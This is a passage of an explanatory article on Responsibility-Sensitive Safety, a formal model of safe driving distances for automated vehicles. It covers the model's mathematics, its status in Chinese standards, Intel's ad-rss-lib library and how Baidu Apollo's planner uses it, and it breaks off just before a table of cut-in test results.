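# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in China: the standard, Intel's open-source library and Baidu Apollo

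## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires of a car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe driving for self-driving cars. It defines how much room a car must keep from other road users and what the car must do when it has less. Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that makes cameras and software for driver assistance, published the model in 2017. Within two years, the Chinese internet company Baidu had said it would build RSS into Apollo, its self-driving platform, and a Chinese industry alliance for intelligent transport had approved a project to develop a standard based on RSS.

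Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua (2017) set out RSS in August 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, presented the model to the public in Seoul that October. The chipmaker Intel had offered about $15.3 billion for Mobileye in March (Fortune, 2017), and it announced on 8 August that its tender offer was complete (Intel, 2017). Intel sold some of its Mobileye shares on the stock market in 2022 but kept most of them.

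Part of their motive was the amount of driving that testing would require. They wanted a self-driving car to cause an accident less than once in a billion hours of driving. To show this by statistics alone, a company would have to record more than a billion hours, roughly what 3.3 million American drivers cover in a year. A proof about the car's behaviour would need far less driving to back it up.

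No car can be safe against everything that others might do. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, a car cannot escape if the vehicles around it all close in at once. The law requires human drivers to take reasonable care, not to be perfect. They cope by making reasonable assumptions about each other, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

### Five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five rules of common sense:

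1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken, so a car that has priority must still brake for one that wrongly pulls out, if there is room to stop.
4. Be careful where the view is limited, for instance beside parked cars that may hide a child.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

They then define each rule formally. The rule about the car in front has the simplest mathematics and shows the open questions most clearly.

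### The safe following distance

Suppose that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as can reasonably be expected. The car behind needs a moment to react, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes to a halt. The gap is safe if the two cars do not touch at any point. The smallest such gap is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

where

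- d is the distance from the nose of the rear car to the tail of the front car;
- v is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake;
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that delay;
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car must apply after the delay;
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

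The first two terms inside the bracket give the distance the rear car covers while it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car must keep. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the result from going negative when the front car is much faster.

In this example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m while it reacts and reaches 21 m/s. The front car needs 25 m to stop. If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car needs another 55 m to stop, and the safe distance is about 40 m. If b_min is 6 m/s², the rear car needs only another 37 m, and the safe distance is 22 m. The table adds two more cases with the same speeds and the same a.

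| ρ | b_min | b_max | Safe distance | As time at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 1.1 s |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34 m | 1.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 65 m | 3.3 s |

The values in the third row are an example from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an independent introduction to the model. The last row treats the front car as if it could stop instantly.

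So two companies can both fully comply with RSS while one follows at nearly twice the distance of the other. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) compares the formula with the advice to new drivers to leave two to three seconds. The 40 m gap just meets that advice, and the 22 m gap falls far short of it. The closer car still complies with the model as long as it is ready to brake harder.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high b_max covers more of what a front car might do but makes driving very defensive, and that traffic could not flow normally with no limit at all. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, perhaps with different values for human drivers, robotic cars, and wet or icy roads. Until someone sets them, a decision to adopt RSS determines rather little about how a car will drive.

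*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a related braking formula with fixed values, which is part of a safety model linked to the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The formula uses a reaction time of 0.75 s, braking of 4 m/s² for the car behind and 7 m/s² for the car in front, and a margin of 2 m. Because these values are fixed, everyone who applies the formula at 20 m/s gets the same distance, 38 m. Some RSS research is moving towards values that change during the drive. *VLM-CASE* (2026) ties the car's assumed braking to the grip of the road surface and adds distance when the car's view ahead is limited.

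### Sideways distance, danger and the proper response

RSS also defines a safe distance to the side. The distance is safe if two neighbouring cars could steer towards each other, with limited sideways acceleration, for the whole response time, then both brake their sideways motion to a stop and still have a small margin between them. The margin is needed because no car holds a perfectly straight line within its lane.

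A situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side on a motorway have no following distance, and cars in single file have no sideways distance, but neither arrangement is dangerous in itself.

The car's proper response then depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If it was the distance to the car ahead, the car behind must not accelerate by more than a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it was the sideways distance, the cars must stop drifting towards each other. In a cut-in, this duty falls mainly on the car changing lanes, since the other is already not moving sideways. If the car changing lanes keeps moving over, the fifth rule requires the other to brake or swerve if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

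When two cars meet head-on, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. The same method applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. With a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², a person standing on a residential street has a zone extending 50 cm in every direction, and a car must be able to stop outside it.

### A layer that checks the planner

The planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the path and speed, usually contains machine learning and heavy numerical optimisation, which make it hard to prove anything about its behaviour. RSS is meant to leave the planner alone and add a small, predictable layer after it. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, describes the original purpose of RSS as a "safety seal" on the car's decisions. In slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, Jack Weast of Intel called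 RSS "a check on AV decision-making".

The planner proposes a manoeuvre, and the layer uses the positions and speeds of surrounding road users, supplied by the car's sensing system, to calculate the safe distances to each of them. If none of the situations is dangerous, the car can carry out the manoeuvre. Otherwise, each dangerous situation limits the car's acceleration, forwards or sideways, and the car must obey the strictest limit. The layer is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same limits, and an engineer can check them by hand.

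Handling the other cars one at a time keeps the amount of computation low, but it works only because the rules never require conflicting actions. For example, RSS has no rule requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a car following such a rule might have to brake for the vehicle ahead at the same moment.

Hasuo notes that this arrangement fits an older control engineering design, the simplex architecture. A complex controller drives most of the time, and a simple one can carry out the proper response. A switch hands control to the simple controller when the safety condition is about to fail, and returns it once the condition holds again. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on the same scheme and treats the whole driving system as a black box. The advantage is that a proof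 has to cover only the switch and the simple controller. However, the planner has no such backup in traffic scenarios for which nobody has yet worked out a rule.

A proper response can be harsh, which reduces comfort and disrupts traffic flow. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative and notes that a car that can no longer stop in time may still be able to avoid a collision by steering.

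Engineers can also use the formulas without letting them control the car, either to score recorded drives or to work out afterwards who was at fault. According to *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024), many approaches use RSS only as an extra validation step and do not build its principles into the planning. A statement that a system "uses RSS" may therefore mean that RSS can apply the brakes, or only that someone has computed the distances.

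### What the paper proves

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove two main results. First, in a single lane, a car that always responds properly will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car does not brake harder than b_max or reverse. Second, there will be no collisions if all road users follow the proper-response rules, including the rules for places they cannot see into.

Both proofs go step by step through time. Two cars cannot collide without first being in a dangerous situation. When the danger begins, the gap is still just large enough for a proper response to avoid contact, because RSS defines a safe distance that way. The danger therefore passes without a crash, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

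*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) used a computer theorem prover to confirm that the distance RSS requires between cars is safe, whether they are driving in the same direction or towards each other. It also proved that any shorter distance would lead to a collision in the worst case. It left the sideways rules for later work.

The theorems depend on several assumptions. The cars must be able to brake and accelerate at the rates the parameters imply. The proof for the following distance also needs b_min to be smaller than b_max, as Hasuo stresses. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, the two could be closest in the middle of the manoeuvre, and the formula covers only its beginning and end. Above all, the sensing system must report other road users correctly.

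The 2017 paper treats sensing separately, proposing three independent subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger, or reports a false one, with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp², where c allows for some overlap between their errors. On this reasoning, about 100,000 test examples could be enough where a billion would otherwise be needed. The result depends on the subsystems failing for mostly unrelated reasons. The paper supports this assumption with examples, such as radar working in bad weather and cameras not mistaking stray metal for an obstacle, but gives no measurements.

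RSS does not guarantee that a car will avoid crashes. At the launch in October 2017, Intel described a "Safe State" in which the car "cannot be the cause of an accident", whatever other vehicles do. This is partly true by definition, because RSS holds a road user responsible for an accident if it failed to respond properly, so a car that responded properly is not to blame even if it is wrecked. Whoever sets the parameters also helps determine who is to blame. For example, if b_max is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 9 m/s² in a dangerous situation, the front car has broken the rules.

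### Four meanings of adoption

In 2019 Mobileye listed the organisations that had supported RSS. They included Baidu, for building RSS into Apollo; the China ITS Industry Alliance, for approving a proposal to base a standard on it; and the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, for citing it in a report. These are very different kinds of support, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

A public endorsement is a statement that a company or agency favours RSS or plans to use it. Making one takes little effort and doesn't require giving any parameter values.

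Mobileye's current RSS page lists a standard from the Chinese alliance, numbered 0116-2019. A standard puts the definitions into a document that others can cite. How much it matters depends on whether anyone has to follow it and whether it sets the numerical values.

With published code, such as Intel's C++ library, anyone can compute the distances and see how the program calculates them, though the code may never run in a vehicle.

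The last meaning is that cars on the road check the planner's commands against RSS before the commands reach the brakes and steering. To establish this, one would want a product's technical documents or driving logs, along with the values its makers chose for ρ, b_min and b_max.

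## The Chinese standard and its legal force

On 8 January 2019, during the CES electronics show, Intel (2019) announced that "China ITS" had approved a proposal to use RSS as the basis for a safety standard on how automated vehicles make decisions. The approval allowed a workgroup to start writing the standard, which Intel called "forthcoming".

Intel would chair the workgroup that was to turn RSS into a standard. The other members it named were the transport ministry's Research Institute of Highway, Tsinghua University, Tongji University, the digital-map company Autonavi and the Beijing Traffic Planning Committee, with more to follow. Intel did not name Baidu as a member, although the same announcement praised Baidu's work on RSS. Although Intel owned Mobileye, which had invented RSS, it described the model as technology-neutral because a company could use it without Mobileye's products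 or help.

The workgroup was to define safety thresholds, dangerous situations and proper responses, and to develop measurements for each of them in driving scenarios particular to China. The 2017 paper had already given these definitions, so the measurements were the more useful part. Intel did not say whether the measurements would include parameter values, such as a response time for Chinese traffic, or only ways of testing a car.

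### Version 1.0

Mobileye now lists a finished document, "Technical Requirement of Safety Assurance of AV Decision Making (0116-2019)", and calls it an approved "1.0 standard". According to Mobileye's one-sentence summary, the standard takes its basic principles of safe planning from RSS, including the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response.

Everything here about the contents of 0116-2019 is based on that sentence. Searches for the number, the English title and a likely Chinese title found neither the text nor a register entry. The drafters, the exact publication date, the formulas, any parameter values and any test methods therefore remain unknown.

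Mobileye's summary matches the first of the workgroup's tasks but does not mention the second, possibly only because the summary is so short. The difference matters because two cars could follow at very different distances and both comply if the standard contains only definitions, whereas the same minimum distance would apply to both at the same speeds if it also fixes the parameter values.

The standard probably came out in 2019, because Chinese standards normally carry their year of issue in their number. If so, the workgroup finished in less than a year. However, another Mobileye page, the undated article *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide*, looks back on CES 2019 and still calls the Chinese standard forthcoming. The article repeats Intel's wording from January 2019 almost exactly, so Mobileye may have copied an old sentence.

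Mobileye's entry for version 1.0 of the Chinese standard is probably more than four years old. The same page describes IEEE 2846, an international standard on a related subject, as forthcoming, but IEEE's working group published it in April 2022. The alliance may have revised or withdrawn the Chinese standard since Mobileye wrote the entry.

### An industry alliance close to the ministry

The alliance's own publications suggest that China ITS is more modest than a state regulator, though Intel's descriptions make it sound like one. In its January announcement, Intel called it "the standards body for the world's largest passenger vehicle market", and Intel's fact sheet, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, places it under the transport ministry.

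One of these is 中关村中交国通智能交通产业联盟's *自动驾驶车辆道路测试与示范应用安全员技能素质要求和评价方法* (2023), a standard on the skills of safety officers, who supervise self-driving vehicles during road tests. The publisher's name means roughly "Zhongguancun Zhongjiao Guotong Intelligent Transport Industry Alliance", which the alliance shortens to C-ITS. Zhongguancun is a technology district in Beijing. The document's cover has the number T/ITS 0132.1-2023 and the label "group standard", the Chinese term for a standard from an association or alliance.

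The number Mobileye gives for the RSS standard fits this series, so the full designation is probably T/ITS 0116-2019. This is an inference from the alliance's name and the four-digit number. The China Intelligent Transportation Systems Association (中国智能交通协会), a different organisation with a similar English name, marks its standards T/CITSA and gives them three-digit numbers.

The alliance has close ties to the transport ministry. Its printed address, 8 Xitucheng Road in Beijing, is the same one the ministry gives for its highway research institute in a draft specification for roadside facilities, *公路工程适应自动驾驶附属设施总体技术规范*. The institute helped draft the safety-officer standard with Tongji University and a Baidu company, so Baidu has worked on the alliance's standards, whether or not it joined the RSS workgroup.

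These ties may explain Intel's description. They do not make the alliance's documents ministry standards, which are a separate category in Chinese law.

### What a group standard can require

China's Standardization Law recognises national, sectoral, local, group and enterprise standards. National standards can be mandatory or recommended. The table follows *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used large language models and worked with experts in China to check the list.

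| Kind | Mark | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | GB | State standards authorities | Products must comply |
| Recommended national | GB/T | State standards authorities | Voluntary; the state encourages use |
| Sectoral | For example JT (transport) or YD (telecommunications) | Ministries | Voluntary; the state encourages use |
| Local | DB | Provincial and some city authorities | Voluntary, within the area |
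| Group | T/ | Associations and industry alliances | Members agree to use it; others may choose to |
| Enterprise | Q/ | A single company | Covers the company's own products and services |

A company may not make, import or sell a product that fails to comply with a mandatory standard. A group standard has no such effect, so a carmaker in China can ignore 0116-2019 without breaking any rule, unless it has agreed to follow the standard. A group standard may add to the mandatory national requirements but may not fall below them.

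A group standard can still gain force from outside. An authority may write it into a permit or a procurement rule, or two companies may include it in a contract. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives an example from Beijing. Another Zhongguancun alliance, known as CMAX, issued a group standard in 2020 for testing a self-driving car on a closed course. The car has to go through this assessment before it can get a permit for road tests, and the results help the authorities decide. A voluntary document has in this way become a practical condition for driving on Beijing's roads. (The CMAX standard's number, T/CMAX 116-01-2020, resembles that of the RSS standard, but the two are unrelated.)

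Companies adopt other group standards because they need a common specification. For example, developers across China now use the China Society of Automotive Engineers' standard for the messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. A group standard can also be a step toward a national one. In 2025 the China Road Traffic Safety Association issued a method for testing in simulation whether automated cars obey traffic rules, and the state is now drafting a mandatory standard on the same subject.

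There is no sign that 0116-2019 has followed any of these paths. The guide's section on key group standards lists none from the alliance, but this is weak evidence because the section is only a selection, and the engineers' society alone has issued more than 100 group standards on connected and automated vehicles.

The standard's age is another reason for doubt. The rules of 中国智能交通协会 require a review within three years of publication, after which the association confirms, revises or withdraws the standard. It also withdraws a group standard once a national or sectoral standard has taken over its content. The alliance behind 0116-2019 is a different body and may have different rules, but it replaced its 2020 standard on safety officers after three years. If it followed a similar schedule for the RSS standard, that standard would have been due for review in 2022.

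### The test of safe driving in the national standards

The state has meanwhile written its own requirements. The first set, GB/T 44721-2024, took effect on 29 September 2024 as a recommended national standard. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with automated driving at Level 3 or above. A Level 3 vehicle drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop without help.

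Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), an active system "shall not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision" (English translation). It must also obey traffic law, meet the reasonable expectations of other road users, and avoid disrupting normal traffic flow. If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to reduce the injuries or damage.

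Much of this resembles RSS, which also builds on reasonable expectations. One clause of the national standard covers areas that the car cannot see into, including those behind obstacles or other vehicles, as does the fourth RSS rule. Unlike RSS, however, the national standard mostly does not define "reasonable" with numbers. Seven of its clauses on general requirements and perception call for "reasonable control strategies", in situations ranging from an object that the car detects but cannot identify to foreseeable misuse by the user. The clause on misuse appears in Code of China's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), another English translation of the standard.

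Suppose two cars are travelling at 72 km/h, 30 m apart. With the values used earlier, RSS requires a gap of 22 m if the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s², so the car can carry on. If it commits to only 4 m/s², RSS requires 40 m, and the car must respond at once. The collision rule in the national standard sets no minimum distance, so an assessor would have to judge whether a crash from that position was foreseeable and preventable, and two assessors might well disagree.

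GB/T 44721-2024 is much more precise about handing control to the driver than about how the car should drive. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to a safe stop. It must also use at least two indicators, such as eye state and head movements, to judge whether the driver is able to take over.

Neither the general requirements nor the first seven clauses on the driving task mention RSS or contain a distance formula. The standard has eight normative references, which are other documents needed to apply it. All are national standards, and 0116-2019 is not among them. A rule on following distance may still appear later in the chapter on the driving task, but the general rule on collisions doesn't depend on one.

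### The mandatory standard of 2026

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory national standard specifically for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, when it fully replaces the recommended standard. Cheng (2026) reported in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that carmakers must build safety systems that cover the whole process before they put vehicles with these driving systems on the road.

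According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the new standard's requirements are meant to make automated driving at least as safe as driving by a qualified and attentive human. They cover how a user switches the system on and off, how the car carries out the driving task, and how a Level 3 car monitors whether its user can take over. The manufacturer must also manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and keep a safety file, a documented case that the system is safe. Inspectors review the file and the company's procedures, then run tests to confirm the claims. Separate national standards describe the test methods for tracks, public roads and simulation.

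A human benchmark is harder to apply than a formula because the people who design and judge the tests have to decide how quickly an attentive driver reacts and how hard that driver brakes. RSS leaves much the same quantities open. A regulator could also fix the values, like the 0.75 s reaction time in the braking formula linked to the UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

The full text of GB 44721-2026 may contain such values. TechNode reported that the final text is public and covers driving tasks, interaction with users, user notices, safety assurance and remote assistance. None of these three accounts mentions RSS, the alliance's standard or a formula for safe distance, but they are brief and could easily have left out a formula or reference.

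The standard that carmakers must now follow came from a subcommittee on connected vehicles under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, while the alliance's ties are to the transport ministry. This is another reason not to expect a link, because work on 0116-2019 had no obvious route into the mandatory standard. The industry ministry instead cites a UN text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and states that the Chinese standard covers all of that regulation's core technical requirements.

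### Where RSS could still count

A manufacturer could use RSS to help meet the mandatory standard. It could put the formulas in its safety file, justify its values for response time and braking, and show that the car always responds properly, which would give inspectors something definite to check. But using RSS would be the company's choice, and a competitor could make its case differently. Very cautious values could also conflict with the 2024 standard, which already prohibits a system from disrupting normal traffic.

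In August 2026 the National People's Congress published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would add a further test. An automated vehicle would have to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before its maker or importer could get approval for it. The mandatory standard for that test went out for public comment in September. RSS would only partly help a vehicle pass, since a car can keep every RSS distance and still run a red light on an empty road.

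Chinese courts decide who pays after a crash by applying the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, as the Supreme People's Court confirmed in an opinion on AI disputes in September 2026. The RSS definition of blame does not decide this. If a defect in the vehicle caused the crash, the victim can claim against the manufacturer or the seller. The court can order companies that hold the driving data to hand it over. Records of a proper response might help a manufacturer argue that its car was not defective, but a judge could still find that the car followed too closely because the manufacturer had chosen the wrong parameter values.

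## Intel's library and what Baidu Apollo does with it

Carmakers in China don't have to follow the alliance's standard. RSS is also available as a C++ library from Intel, ad-rss-lib, which calculates the RSS distances and responses and which any developer can download. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the library's GitHub repository dates from 13 February 2019. The first public release probably came between then and June, when *Towards Standardization of AV Safety* (Gaßmann, Oboril and colleagues, 2019), presented at an IEEE conference in Paris, described the library.

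### From a list of objects to limits on acceleration

The library starts from a list of the road users around the car, with their positions and speeds. A company that installs the library has to write code that converts its own sensor data into this list. The code must also classify each road user as being on the car's road, on a road that crosses it, or in an open space such as a car park.

Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* describes what happens next:

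1. The library pairs the car with each road user on the list. Intel calls each pair a "constellation".
2. For each pair, it compares the actual distances, lengthwise and sideways, with the safe ones.
3. If both are too short, it applies the proper response for whichever distance became unsafe last.
4. It combines the responses for all the pairs, keeping the strictest one for each direction: forwards, left and right.

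The result is a set of limits on the car's acceleration. The third step depends on what happened earlier, so the library has to store each pair's history. Intel's *FAQ* warns developers not to delete the program objects that hold this history.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a lorry moving at the same speed. With a response time of 0.5 s and b_min at 4 m/s², the safe distance is the 40 m worked out earlier, so the gap is too short and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time. A van on the left has also just come too close sideways, so the car must stop drifting left. The library passes on both limits because they concern different directions. If an oncoming car also required braking, but less hard, the library would keep the stricter limit from the lorry.

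A company that uses ad-rss-lib must write the code that applies the library's limits to the brake and steering commands. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* explains that a generic version of this code is impossible because the commands differ from one system to another. The company must also choose the parameter values, which appear in the library only as variables. These values determine how much room the car keeps, and the company's code determines whether it brakes when it has less.

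### Bends and changing lane widths

The RSS formulas assume constant acceleration, which is hard to satisfy on real roads because RSS measures positions relative to the lane. If the lane's width is the unit, a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² is 0.25 lane widths per second squared in a 4 m lane and 0.5 in a 2 m lane, so the figure jumps when a car moves from one to the other. Bends cause a similar problem along the lane. In a half-circle bend with an inner radius of 50 m, a 4 m lane is 157 m long at its inner edge and 170 m at its outer edge.

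Intel's library merges all the lanes that matter to a pair of vehicles into one strip of road, measured in metres. Where the strip bends or changes width, the library uses the worst case for each vehicle's position, which has the same effect as making both vehicles larger. The car may behave more cautiously than RSS requires, but the arithmetic is simple enough for the limited computers that run safety functions. Intel's engineers considered a more exact method that would recalculate positions in small time steps, but it would have needed detailed knowledge of each lane's shape.

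The company has to convert the resulting limits back to the car's own lane. A car in a bend must accelerate sideways to stay in its lane, so a limit of zero sideways movement must be measured relative to the lane. Code that doesn't account for this could steer the car off the road.

### Which RSS rules the library covers

Intel lists the first three of the five RSS rules as implemented and the other two as "not implemented yet". Its description of junctions shows that the implementation of the third rule also has a gap.

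| RSS rule | In the library |
|---|---|
| Do not hit the car in front | Yes |
| Do not cut in recklessly | Yes |
| Right of way is given, not taken | Partly |
| Be careful where the view is limited | No |
| Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another | No |

When two cars approach a junction, the library checks whether the car without priority was able to stop before the junction. If so, that car must brake and the other may continue. If not, but the cars are a safe distance apart, the leading car may continue and the one behind must follow the required braking pattern. Otherwise both must brake. Intel acknowledges that, as a result, the library does not make the car with priority brake when the other car could have stopped but drives on anyway. The third rule is meant to cover exactly this case.

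The library also always treats two cars at a junction as too close sideways, so it may require braking even when they would have passed each other with plenty of room.

The library omits the fifth rule because it has no information about the free space around the car. It cannot determine whether a swerve would take the car into an obstacle or off the road, so it only limits the car's movement and never starts an evasive manoeuvre. The planner can still swerve or brake harder within those limits.

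Intel's engineers worked on the fourth rule in *Application of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in areas with limited visibility* (Gassmann, Dey and colleagues, 2024), which applies RSS to places hidden from a car's sensors. But the GitHub page for Intel's *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety* still lists such places among the library's omissions.

### Later versions and the end of maintenance

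The early library also excluded pedestrians, cyclists, car parks and wide roundabouts, according to an older description preserved in *ad rss lib*, a copy of the project. Version 2 added support for digital maps, version 3 improved how the library forms pairs, and version 4 added pedestrians and roads without lanes. Cyclists now appear on neither Intel's list of omissions nor its list of what the library covers.

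Much of the later work on the library was maintenance. Intel's *Releases* lists a correction in version 4.4.1 to how the library handles the small sideways margin in RSS. Two versions of the library can therefore produce different results for the same traffic and parameters, so it matters which version a driving system contains.

Version 5.0.0 of the library's map component came out on 9 July 2025, according to PyPI's *recent updates for ad-rss-map-integration* (2025). Intel archived the repository on 7 August, making it read-only. In a notice on the GitHub page, Intel says it will provide no further bug fixes, updates or support, and invites anyone who still needs the library to maintain their own copy. The notice doesn't include a reason for the decision.

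Developers had made 138 such copies by February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Copying a project on GitHub takes only a few clicks, so the number is a sign of interest but not of use in vehicles. A company that relies on the code now has to find and fix bugs in it without Intel's help.

### What Baidu promised in 2018

Baidu committed to RSS before the library's repository existed. In July 2018 it announced plans to integrate the model into both the Apollo open platform and Apollo Pilot, the commercial version it was developing for several Chinese carmakers. Intel's *Baidu to Integrate Mobileye’s Responsibility Sensitive Safety Model Into Apollo Program* describes the plan, under which Baidu intended to "commercially deploy" RSS.

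In Apollo Pilot, the RSS formulas were to be combined with an existing safety model called "DPS". Intel did not explain the abbreviation or how the model worked, so it is unclear whether RSS would be able to overrule DPS or would be one of several inputs to it. Only the first arrangement would provide the separate checking layer that Mobileye recommended in the same announcement.

Baidu and Mobileye also agreed to check RSS against Chinese driving styles and road situations, and to jointly publish any resulting changes to the model. This work could have produced parameter values for Chinese traffic. The announcement included no deadline for the work or for putting RSS into either version of Apollo.

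Under the agreement, Baidu also planned to adopt Mobileye's 12-camera kit, with its computer-vision hardware and software, and to provide it to Chinese carmakers as part of its own offering. Mobileye therefore stood to gain customers in China as well as support for its safety model.

### The demonstration at CES

Baidu demonstrated RSS at a news conference at CES on 8 January 2019. Intel called it the world's first open-source implementation of the model, but did not say whether the audience saw a car on a road, a simulation or something else. Intel's own repository was created five weeks after the demonstration.

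Baidu may have written the code itself or used Intel's library before Intel put it on GitHub. The evidence fits the second explanation better. A later Intel fact sheet credits Baidu with having "incorporated" the first open-source implementation, a word that suits code written elsewhere. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), a paper on a motion planner that extends RSS, reports that the developers of an open-source C++ library combined it with Apollo. Intel's GitHub page describes ad-rss-lib as "already integrated and used" in Apollo.

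But none of these sources gives a date for the integration, so Baidu could have started with its own code and switched to Intel's library later. If Baidu did show Intel's library at CES, that version almost certainly could not handle pedestrians or cyclists.

### The RSS task in Apollo's planner

Apollo's published code is better evidence than the announcements. Apollo's planner sorts driving into scenes, such as following a lane or making an emergency stop. *SafePlanner* (2026), a paper on testing the planner, counts 14 scenes. Each scene consists of stages, and each stage runs a series of small programs called tasks. The planner selects the scene again in every cycle.

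The RSS check is one of these tasks. *Apollo Planning决策规划代码详细解析 (7)*, a developer's blog post about version 6.0, reproduces the settings for following a lane, which list 15 active tasks ending with RSS_DECIDER. The earlier tasks decide whether to change lanes, work out a path and calculate the speed along it, so the planner already has a path and a speed profile when the RSS task runs.

These settings apply only to lane following. It is unconfirmed whether the RSS task also runs in Apollo's other scenes. This matters most at junctions, where the right-of-way rule applies, because Apollo has separate scenes for them, such as one for turning right at traffic lights without a protected signal.

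贺 (2019), in *开发者说丨Planning 模块源代码分析*, a code guide on Baidu's website, describes four planners in Apollo and says developers can add or remove tasks by editing a settings file. The RSS task is in the task list for the public-road planner. In the lane-following list, a # sign in front of an older speed optimiser switches it off. Adding the same sign in front of RSS_DECIDER would remove the RSS check, so a company can build its system on Apollo without RSS.

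### Does the result change how the car drives?

At the end of each cycle, the planner sends a message to the control module, which operates the accelerator, brakes and steering. Besides the planned trajectory, the message has space for a record named RSSInfo, with nine values:

- whether the situation is safe under RSS;
- the current distance lengthwise and the distance that RSS requires;
- the lowest and highest permitted acceleration forwards, to the left and to the right.

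In the lorry example, with the same parameter values, the record would mark the situation as unsafe and give the two distances as 30 m and 40 m.

The library checks every road user on its list, but the record has room for only one pair of distances. It contains no sideways distances and does not identify which road user the pair refers to. This suggests that Apollo reports on a single vehicle, perhaps the nearest one ahead, though it may check others without reporting their distances.

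The library also bases its checks on current positions and speeds. Although the task runs at the end of the list, it therefore does not test the planned trajectory, and an "unsafe" result means that the car is too close now.

The record does not change the trajectory by itself. The planned points and the emergency-stop command are separate parts of the message. RSS would restrain the car only if the RSS task altered the plan or the control module read the limits and applied them.

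Judging by Intel's FAQ, Apollo's open platform probably calculates the RSS limits without enforcing them. Intel says there that RSS sits in Apollo's planning module "to provide additional information" for use in planning. For the driving simulator CARLA, Intel lists both a checker and an optional component that restricts the car, but it mentions no such component for Apollo.

In the code that Apollo's traffic-light stage uses, the planner combines the path and speed into a trajectory only after the last task has finished. If lane following works the same way, the RSS task could still lower the speed despite its place in the list. The task's source code would show whether it does, which road users it checks, and which values it uses for ρ, b_min and b_max. These points remain unconfirmed.

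It is also unclear how the RSS code has changed over time. For versions 3.5 and 5.0, the only evidence is general statements that Apollo had adopted RSS. After 6.0, Apollo reorganised the software into reusable packages in version 8.0, according to its project description, and then released version 9.0. These later releases may have moved, changed or removed the RSS task. Intel's GitHub page still described the library as part of Apollo when Intel archived it in 2025, but that description may have been years old.

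The open platform also differs from the software in Baidu's commercial vehicles. According to a disclaimer from Apollo, the platform contains only the source code for models, algorithms and processes, and commercial versions add protection against cyberattacks. The commercial versions may differ in other ways too, so even reading all of the RSS task's code would not show what runs in a car that Baidu or a carmaker puts on the road.

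## Tests on Chinese driving data and use on the road

There appear to be no published tests of RSS inside Apollo. The best measurements of how RSS performs in Chinese traffic come from Xuesong Wang and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai. They picked out dangerous moments from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, a large set of recordings of people's everyday driving. They then recreated those moments in simulation and replaced the human driver with a controller that follows RSS.

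Xiangbin Wu of Intel, which then owned Mobileye, co-wrote most of these papers, so they are not independent of the company. In 2018 Baidu and Mobileye promised to check RSS against Chinese driving. These papers are the closest thing to that check, though there is no sign that Baidu took part.

### Cut-ins

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*, studied 200 cut-ins in which the time to collision fell below 3 seconds. The time to collision is how long two vehicles have before they hit if neither changes speed.

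The researchers compared the human driver, an adaptive cruise control system, and the same system with RSS added. The table shows how much the version with RSS improved on the other two, on average per event.

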